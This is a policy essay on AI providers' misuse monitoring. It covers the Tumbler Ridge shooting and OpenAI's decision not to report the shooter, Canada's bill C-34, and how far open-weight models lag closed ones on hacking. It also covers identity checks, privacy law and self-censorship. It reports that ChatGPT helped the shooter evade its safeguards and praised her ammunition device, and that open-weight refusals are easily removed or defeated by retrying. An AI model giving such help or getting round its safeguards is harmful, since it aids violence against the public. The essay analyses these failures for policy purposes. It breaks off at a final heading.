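OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Some employees who debated the case thought her posts pointed to real violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard. The decision not to report her was defensible under OpenAI's own rule, since the attack came almost eight months later. But that is a reason to doubt the rule, because a threat can be serious long before it is imminent.

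OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's then premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports. The looser criteria, under which OpenAI would have reported the shooter, may have been in place before the shooting. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had started working on them with experts several months earlier. If they were in place, OpenAI could have applied them to people it had already banned, but O'Leary didn't say in her letter whether anyone did. Re-examining the most serious old cases whenever the rules change would take fairly little work, because reviewers have already identified them.

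OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged beforehand, and didn't mention the shooter's account. It says OpenAI asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later. None of this could have saved the victims, but it suggests that OpenAI had no established way to pass on an urgent warning in Canada. O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts.

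Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. The police might have found weapons or arranged help for her, or they might have had one conversation and left. It would be useful to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without reporting, and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. Reporting every such account would have been an easy choice in hindsight if there were only ten, but the police could hardly have investigated 100,000 properly.

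The case concerns reporting a threat, not help with a weapon of mass destruction, though later news reports blur the distinction slightly. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid its safeguards. In November it reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

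If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop the model from helping her, which is a separate failure from not calling the police. But the reports don't show that she needed the help, since people have carried out many school shootings without a chatbot.

Outsiders have struggled to check what happened. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its exchanges with the shooter, then opened an investigation in June when the company didn't comply. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce it, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Several victims and their families are suing the company, as is the province. Niki Sharma, the province's departing attorney general, has urged the incoming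 government to continue its lawsuit.

### Should the law require reports?

Existing law may not require AI companies to warn anyone. Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, says a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. This makes it hard to hold a company liable for failing to alert the police.

Canada's government introduced a digital safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It was still before Parliament at the end of September, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Niki Sharma had also asked for changes to the Criminal Code, but Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough.

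The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, leaves the details of police reporting to a new commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when a company should tell the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury. This wording doesn't mention imminence, so the commission could ask companies to report people much earlier than OpenAI's rule does. Those reports could include someone in the early stages of making a pathogen, but also many people who are only angry.

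In the earlier example, the detector flagged 99 dangerous people, and reviewers remained suspicious of 94 of them. A standard low enough to report all 99 would add the other five. But if it also meant reporting 10 per cent of the harmless people the detector had flagged, instead of 1 per cent, the police would receive about 9,000 more false reports and might have less time for each of the 99 real ones.

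Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue will push companies to monitor their users more. The bill says companies needn't search proactively for harmful content. But it also requires a chatbot to break off immediately if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill somebody, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. A chatbot can't do this unless some system examines what every user types. The bill would therefore require at least automatic screening, though it wouldn't require a person to read the conversations or the company to keep them.

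The bill would also make companies disclose how many reports they make to police and what criteria they use, if they have any. They would have to publish this, except for the circumstances of individual reports and anything that could harm an investigation. Police forces could then publish how many of the reports led them to a real threat. With both numbers, outsiders could work out how many harmless people companies report for every dangerous one, and a commission could adjust its guidelines based on evidence rather than in reaction to the most recent tragedy.

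## What monitoring cannot reach

Someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can open an account with a less careful company, or download a model and need no account. The argument for access monitoring assumes, as premise 4, that such people can't easily get equal help elsewhere. This seems true of the newest abilities, but only for some months after they appear. Researchers have measured how long this period lasts fairly well for hacking but hardly at all for biology.

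### Safeguards that the user can remove

A provider's checks don't reach someone who runs an open-weight model privately. A developer can publish a classifier with the model, but people who download both can run the model without the classifier. If the developer later finds a weakness in the model's safeguards, it can't fix the copies people already have.

Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, so it comes with the files, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this training as often easy to reverse.

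Attackers may not need to change the files. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful, though AISI has had similar experience with other open-weight models.

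### Other ways around a ban

A banned user can also switch to a hosted service that does little monitoring. ARTEX's users, for example, mostly chose Chinese models that didn't refuse. Companies other than the developer can host open-weight models, so a customer doesn't need to know how to run one. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A hosting company could monitor its customers, but those customers can get the same model from another host.

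An attacker who borrows or steals a vetted account gets past the identity check. But the provider still runs its classifiers on the requests and logs them, so this route is riskier for the attacker than using a private copy of an open-weight model.

Someone could also steal the files of a closed model. The thief could then use the model without any monitoring, and so could anyone else if the thief published the files. An ordinary criminal would probably find the theft very difficult. A government might manage it but would have reasons to keep the model to itself. Checking customers does not prevent such a theft, so companies also have to protect the files.

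### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker will presumably choose the easiest route that gives enough help. Open-weight models are the hardest route to block, so premise 4 depends heavily on how far they lag behind closed models.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score for general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are rather uncertain. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point average gap.

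AISI measured only hacking, and its results from July 2026 cover two Chinese open-weight models. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks such as "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack described earlier. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before its release, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's overall estimate is therefore that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

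This slightly overstates V4-Pro's ability. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking when it came out. AISI treats simulated networks like this one as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

There are several newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's hacking index to assess GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up how long before each open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same general score.

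| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Mozilla, September, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
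| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

The delay also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out since.

Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 15 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and I distrust such a long extrapolation from two fitted curves.

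Other evidence suggests that the true gap is larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may make them perform worse.

Computing for longer can narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's closed o3-mini.

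All these estimates are based on past results, and AISI warns that its own doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint British and American test in July provided some evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of them, while the best closed models averaged about 20. People turned away from the best closed models in July could therefore get help elsewhere, but that help was clearly worse.

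#### Why the delay for biology is unknown

Neither Epoch AI's figure nor AISI's shows how long the delay is for biology. A general index like Epoch AI's can hide large differences between skills. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI tested only hacking and says its results can't be extended to other abilities.

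The limited evidence suggests that open-weight models score only slightly below closed ones on written tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes what OpenAI found before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, did about as well.

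But the Active Site trial showed that models can score high on tests and still give novices little help in a real laboratory. The delay that matters is the time between the first closed model that substantially helps someone make a weapon and the first open-weight model that does. No published trial has shown that any closed model gives that much help, so nobody can measure this delay yet.

### What a few months are worth

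If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and an open-weight model has it in six months, monitoring can keep that ability from attackers only for those six months. As long as closed models keep improving and stay ahead, monitoring also keeps attackers about six months behind the best models. How much this helps depends on what defenders do with the time.

If defenders start work when the closed model appears, the delay reduces the time they are exposed:

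time exposed = time defenders need − delay

If they need less time than the delay, they aren't exposed at all. The table uses invented figures for the time defenders need.

| Defence | Time needed | Time exposed after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software fix, installed promptly | 1 month | None |
| Software fix, installed slowly | 12 months | 6 months |
| New biological defences | 36 months | 30 months |

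Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose first partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026, is an example of defenders using a delay. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and Fasano and colleagues consider that model, like Mythos Preview, good at building complete attacks without human help. If a company had fixed a flaw by then and its customers had installed the fix, someone with GLM-5.3 could not exploit it against them.

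Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies therefore lose part of their head start if they publish a fix well before they deliver it.

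Biological defences take much longer. Scientists developed the Covid-19 vaccines at record speed, but the first emergency approvals still came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so early preparation would mean measures such as better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and faster vaccine production.

A delay can save lives even if it is much shorter than the time defenders need. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, shortening the exposure by six months would prevent about 5,000 expected deaths. But in the table's example, people would remain exposed for five-sixths of the original time. If nobody uses the six months to build defences, the world will be no safer afterwards.

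A short delay is also less effective against a patient attacker. Someone who expects to spend years on a pathogen can work on other parts of the project while waiting for the next open-weight release. While a criminal gang waits, it loses money and its targets may fix their systems.

### Can anyone make the delay longer?

#### Withholding some open releases

Developers could keep the weights of their most dangerous models private, or governments could require them to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised this as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but says there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models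 so far.

Tests may also fail to show when a release is too dangerous. If developers compare each new model only with those already public, as Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases. To catch this, a developer would need to compare its model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release.

Withholding weights deprives users of some advantages. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. The order of 12 June 2026 made that last advantage more important outside the United States. The suspension of Fable 5 created an opening for Chinese competitors, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models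 as one way for smaller countries to protect themselves against losing access again.

Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

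Developers can also compromise by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the model under a licence that allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Two weeks is probably too short to find and fix thousands of flaws. A delay of several months would give defenders much more time and still let everyone have the model eventually.

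#### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Unlike training a model to refuse, this leaves no safeguard for the user to switch off. This approach seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help fix one.

The main objection to removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that users can put it back. They can train the model further on scientific papers or give it the papers to read. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. An attacker would still have to find the right material and know that it was right, which a novice might not manage. Removing knowledge therefore probably does more against amateurs than against trained biologists.

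#### Watching cloud computers

Cloud companies could in principle monitor some use of the largest open-weight models, because most people can't run them at home. Kimi K3's files, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Monitoring the cloud would work less well for smaller models, which attackers could run on their own machines. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below, but those models will improve. GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index even though it has only 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Cloud monitoring therefore adds a second delay, which lasts until a model that fits on the attacker's own machine is good enough.

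A small attack may also use too little computing for a cloud company to notice. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attacks cost an estimated $46 per run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company could instead look for the files of known dangerous models, but users can alter or encrypt them. Cloud monitoring seems better suited to finding a gang that attacks thousands of companies than someone who asks a model a few questions about a virus.

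#### International agreement

One country can't do much about open-weight models on its own, because people everywhere can download them. According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one on 3 December. Attackers would therefore lose almost nothing if only American companies stopped releasing weights, and would be set back about three months if only Chinese companies did.

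An agreement between the two countries could achieve much more. Together they control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Open publication of a model's weights would also be easy to detect, unlike secret training. But Chinese companies use open releases to win customers abroad, and other countries want models that neither government can switch off. The agreement would probably have to offer those countries reliable access to hosted models in return.

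The remaining 10 per cent of computing power would still be far more than an attacker needs to run a model. An agreement could therefore slow the release of dangerous models, but it couldn't control the ones people had already downloaded.

A writer for Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. This is good long-term advice, but governments need time to follow it, and withholding access gives them some. The advice is also about hacking, and people cannot be protected against a new pathogen as quickly as computer systems can be secured.

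### Where would monitoring stop?

If attackers respond to monitoring by moving elsewhere, governments will always have a reason to extend it. A government might start by monitoring hosted models, then cloud companies and sales of powerful chips, and finally what people run on their own computers. That last step would come uncomfortably close to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

Each extension of monitoring is harder to justify than the one before. Suppose that monitoring hosted models would stop 40 of 100 attackers, monitoring clouds another 15, and inspecting private computers another 10. The inspections would intrude on far more people and stop the fewest attackers. A government should judge them by those 10 attackers alone, because it could stop the other 55 without them.

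This limits how much monitoring the argument can justify, as long as the harm from each attack is also limited. If each attacker would kill 100 people, inspecting everyone's computer would prevent 1,000 deaths, and many people would think that too few to justify the intrusion. If any one of them could kill a billion, almost any intrusion would seem justified, and the argument would have no more of a limit than Bostrom's. The evidence on uplift doesn't show that a single attacker could do that much harm.

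There may also be better places to stop an attacker than their computer. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, so a government could watch a few suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order. A hacker still has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed. Once a model is freely available, concentrating on these points makes more sense than pursuing every copy.

Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to compulsory data collection, surveillance and restrictions on distributing models. Whether such measures would help depends on how the attacker got the model, which governments may not consider carefully after a disaster. Better monitoring might have stopped an attacker who used a hosted model under their own name, but if the attacker used an open-weight model, stricter checks on the customers of hosted models would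 be the wrong response.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen, all specific enough to be proved wrong. Distributors matter here because a company that hosts or shares an open-weight model may be the last one able to refuse a customer. If CSIS is right that AI will change terrorism gradually, there may be no single attack that tests the predictions clearly.

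## What monitoring does to privacy

The fifth premise is that the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks and that no lighter measure works as well. The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a provider looking for a few attackers has to search everybody else's conversations too.

Monitoring can harm users in four ways. Conversations that users meant to keep private may be read by someone else. Users may have to give up their anonymity. They may stop asking certain questions because they think someone is watching. And whoever holds the records gains power over the people in them, including the power to embarrass or prosecute them. The table shows how three parts of monitoring contribute to these harms.

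| Loss | Automatic scanning | Storage | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of intimate conversations | Only if it leads to a flag | Makes leaks and court orders possible | Causes it directly |
| Loss of anonymity | Can suggest who a user is | Ties a name to past conversations | Can reveal a user who gave no name |
| Self-censorship | Some, if users know about it | More, since a question can resurface later | Probably the most |
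| Power for the record holder | Allows a search of everyone | Allows a search of the past | Adds little |

Identity checks also take away anonymity, and they do so before the user has typed a word.

Storing conversations puts far more people at risk than human review does. In the earlier example of 100 million users, reviewers examined about 100,000 who were harmless, but a leak could expose all 100 million.

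Monitoring accounts for only part of this storage. Companies also keep conversations so that users can return to them, and Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Privacy Update*. Monitoring mainly adds storage that users can't switch off. OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days, but its *US privacy policy* (2026) lets it keep content for longer, with no fixed limit, if it has banned the content or the account.

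### If only a machine reads it

The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a machine can't invade anyone's privacy by collecting and sorting data, because computers aren't sentient. He was defending government surveillance, but the argument fits misuse classifiers well. If a classifier examines a message about a divorce, finds nothing about pathogens and keeps no record, nobody has learned about the divorce.

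Posner's argument works for exposure, as long as the classifier keeps nothing and raises no flag. But automated classification can affect people even if no human sees their conversations. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company estimates users' ages from signals such as the general topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service. If the system classifies an adult as someone who may be under 18, it moves them to a restricted version for teenagers. They can accept the restrictions or remove them by showing their face or an identity document to the verification company Persona, so the mistake gives them a reason to hand over more personal data.

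The argument also barely addresses self-censorship, because that depends on what users believe might happen to their words. It doesn't address the power that monitoring gives to whoever controls it. Somebody could change a classifier's instructions so that it looks for union organisers instead of pathogens.

### Where the passport and the face scan go

Persona holds the images from Claude's identity checks, but Anthropic is the "data controller", meaning it decides how Persona may use them and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images or share them for marketing, but it will disclose them in response to valid legal demands.

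Anthropic has not published how long it keeps identity documents, selfies, videos or facial geometry templates, the measurements of a face that software uses to recognise it. CyberInsider found no retention periods for them in the company's privacy policy. According to The State of AI, a spokesperson did not say when Anthropic has the data deleted, whereas the games company Roblox, another Persona customer, promises to delete users' images immediately after processing.

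| Check | What the AI company can see | How long Persona keeps the images |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, identity | The document and selfie, through Persona's platform | Not published |
| OpenAI, age | A birth date or an age estimate | Up to 7 days |
| OpenAI, identity | Not stated in its help page | Not stated in its help page |

The seven-day promise covers only OpenAI's age checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which describes the separate checks for access to certain models and programmes, gives no retention period.

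Persona tells users that the business requesting an identity check decides how long to keep their documents. In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona promises to delete facial geometry as soon as a verification is complete, but that policy covers checks where Persona itself is the data controller, so it may not apply to Claude users.

The retention period determines how much a thief could take. If Persona checked 10,000 people a day for a client, it would hold about 70,000 people's documents at any time under a seven-day limit and about 11 million people's under a three-year limit. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a contractor, not Persona, and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government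 ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesman Michael Aciman also gave appeals as the reason for its checks, and said they were for a small number of flagged accounts. Anthropic's help page describes a wider use, including checks before someone can use certain capabilities.

An Illinois law on biometric data gives users one way to challenge how AI companies collect it. *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures* (Hanson, 2026) describes a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic scanned users' faces without telling them in writing how long it would keep the data. The plaintiff, José Enrique Ortiz Colón, says that Anthropic made him upload his driving licence to recover his account and then photographed him with his device's camera (Sostav, *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*). No court has ruled on these claims. The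 damages could be large, since the plaintiff in a similar suit against xAI seeks $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *Not Just A Selfie*, 2026).

#### The claims about Persona

In February 2026, security researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's code exposed on a server that the US government had authorised for official use. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the researchers claim that the platform can report suspicious activity directly to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and can add selfies to lists of faces that it keeps for up to three years.

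Persona fixed the exposure and said it did not work with federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona's founder, Rick Song, wrote that OpenAI doesn't use Persona's face matching for watchlists, according to Blaze Media's *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* (2026).

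Banks have to report suspicious transactions, so it isn't surprising that a company selling identity checks to financial firms has software for reporting them. The code doesn't show that anyone has sent a chatbot user's selfie to the Treasury. But if the same platform can both check identities and file reports, users depend on settings they can't inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the suspicion considerably by publishing which of Persona's functions they have switched on.

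### Who can read the conversations in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection generally doesn't extend to information people give to a third party, such as bank records or the telephone numbers they dial. If courts applied this third-party doctrine strictly to chatbots, police could read conversations without a warrant.

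The US Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In 2018 it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had asked Google about every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. The court ruled that this was a search, even though it covered only a short period and Google held the data. It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people store on a company's servers but still reasonably regard as their own.

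*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) draws a two-part test from the decision: the third-party doctrine doesn't apply if the data is highly sensitive and the user did not share it for the company to see or use.

Chatbot conversations easily meet the first condition, but the second is less clear. Users want the service to process their words, though most presumably don't want its employees to read them. The government could also point out that OpenAI tells users in its privacy policy that it monitors their content for misuse. Courts will probably require a warrant for conversations, given the comparison with emails, but *Chatrie* doesn't settle the question. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* notes that the justices disagreed about how far the protection reaches beyond location data.

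A company's monitoring policy can weaken its users' legal position. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that a fraud defendant couldn't use lawyer-client privilege to keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities, so the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The Fourth Amendment is a separate question from privilege, but prosecutors may try the same reasoning there.

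#### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to regulate access to emails and other data that companies store for their customers. It generally stops such companies from volunteering the contents of messages, with exceptions that include emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In practice, police now get a warrant for contents. The act protects users' anonymity less well, because police can get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance.

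It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. It applies to services that carry messages between people and to services that store or process data for the public, and a chatbot isn't quite like either. If a court decided it didn't cover them, a company's own policy would be the main limit on what it volunteered to the authorities. OpenAI's policy lets it share data with authorities if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, which is far broader than its public rule of calling the police only about serious threats. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that Anthropic may also share conversations with police on a good-faith belief, without a court order.

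#### Twenty million conversations

Private litigants can demand conversations too. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times'* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld this order in January 2026.

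None of the users in the sample had done anything to attract attention, and the case did not involve weapons or hacking. A court may stop a company from deleting conversations it promised to delete, so the only reliable way to keep a conversation out of a lawsuit is not to store it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* cites the company's contract with the user and its legitimate interests among these grounds. To rely on a legitimate interest, a company has to establish a legal version of premise 5 by showing that it needs the data for that purpose and that the user's rights don't outweigh its interest.

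Monitoring is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would work about as well. A classifier that checks each message and keeps nothing passes this test fairly easily if the danger is real. Keeping every conversation for 30 days is harder to justify, because the company has to show that doing so reveals patterns the classifier alone would miss. Keeping them for three years would need much stronger evidence, which no company has published. Necessary monitoring must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. This could be true for questions about growing pathogens but not for questions about gardening.

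Face scans are subject to stricter rules because, as PPC Land points out, biometric data is a special category under the GDPR. A company usually needs explicit consent to use it for identification, and users must be free to refuse. The State of AI mentions a Reddit user who said in April that refusing verification had made their paid Claude plan unusable. If that is typical, a regulator could reasonably doubt that users consent freely. They would have a freer choice if they could offer another form of proof, such as confirmation from an employer.

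European rulings on chatbots have so far dealt more with the legal grounds for using data than with the monitoring of dangerous users. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it hadn't properly identified those grounds. The same year, the EU's highest court held that data without names may still be personal for a company that can link it back to people, even if it isn't for others who can't. An AI company that replaces names with code numbers but keeps the key must therefore still follow data protection law.

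A law that forced companies to give governments general access to conversations would be harder to defend in court. The same court held in 2015 that giving authorities general access to the contents of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so no benefit could justify it.

### Do people stop asking?

The best-known evidence on self-censorship comes from the period after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the revelations, visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how he measured the drop. The groups of articles he used for comparison didn't show the same fall.

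People planning attacks are far too rare to account for a drop that large, so nearly all of those who stayed away must have been harmless. But this was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have contributed to the drop. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations.

In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, but reminded only some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to give an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered surveillance justified. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and only shortly after the reminder.

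PEN, an organisation that defends free expression, surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

These studies all concern governments, which can imprison people. People may worry less about an AI company that can only close their account, or they may worry more because they tell a chatbot things they would never look up on Wikipedia. The effect is probably real, but its size for chatbots is unknown. Providers could measure it by telling a random group of users more about monitoring, then comparing how often that group and other users ask about health, politics or crime. They could count these questions without reading individual conversations.

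Self-censorship also makes monitoring less effective, because providers can discover only the plans that people still type.

### How a contact-tracing app became police evidence

Function creep is the gradual use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. In March 2020, for example, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other so that officials could trace people exposed to Covid-19. The minister in charge said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80 per cent of residents had the app or an equivalent device.

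That month another minister told parliament that police could also obtain the data under a general law on criminal investigations. Police had already sought it in a murder case. The minister who had made the promise admitted that he hadn't thought of that law at the time. Parliament responded by restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

The government collected the data for a good reason, and an older law already allowed the police to demand it, so nobody had to break the law. An AI company's promise to use its logs only against misuse has the same weakness, because the police may be able to demand the logs for other purposes.

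Three kinds of limit would help:

- A limit on purpose would need to be in a statute that overrides other police powers. It could say, for example, that nobody may use records kept for misuse monitoring except to investigate planned killings and serious cyberattacks. Parliament could still lengthen the list later, but it would have to do so openly.
- A limit on time protects people even if a later government changes the rules. TraceTogether deleted records after 25 days unless officials needed them for contact tracing, so police couldn't use it to reconstruct years of somebody's life.
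- A limit on access could require a second person's approval and an outside audit for each search. Anthropic already logs its reviewers' access. That should discourage an employee from looking up an ex-partner, but it can't stop a search that the company or a court has approved.

The time limit seems the most reliable of these because nobody can search deleted data. It also weakens detection the most.

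### What civil-liberties groups want

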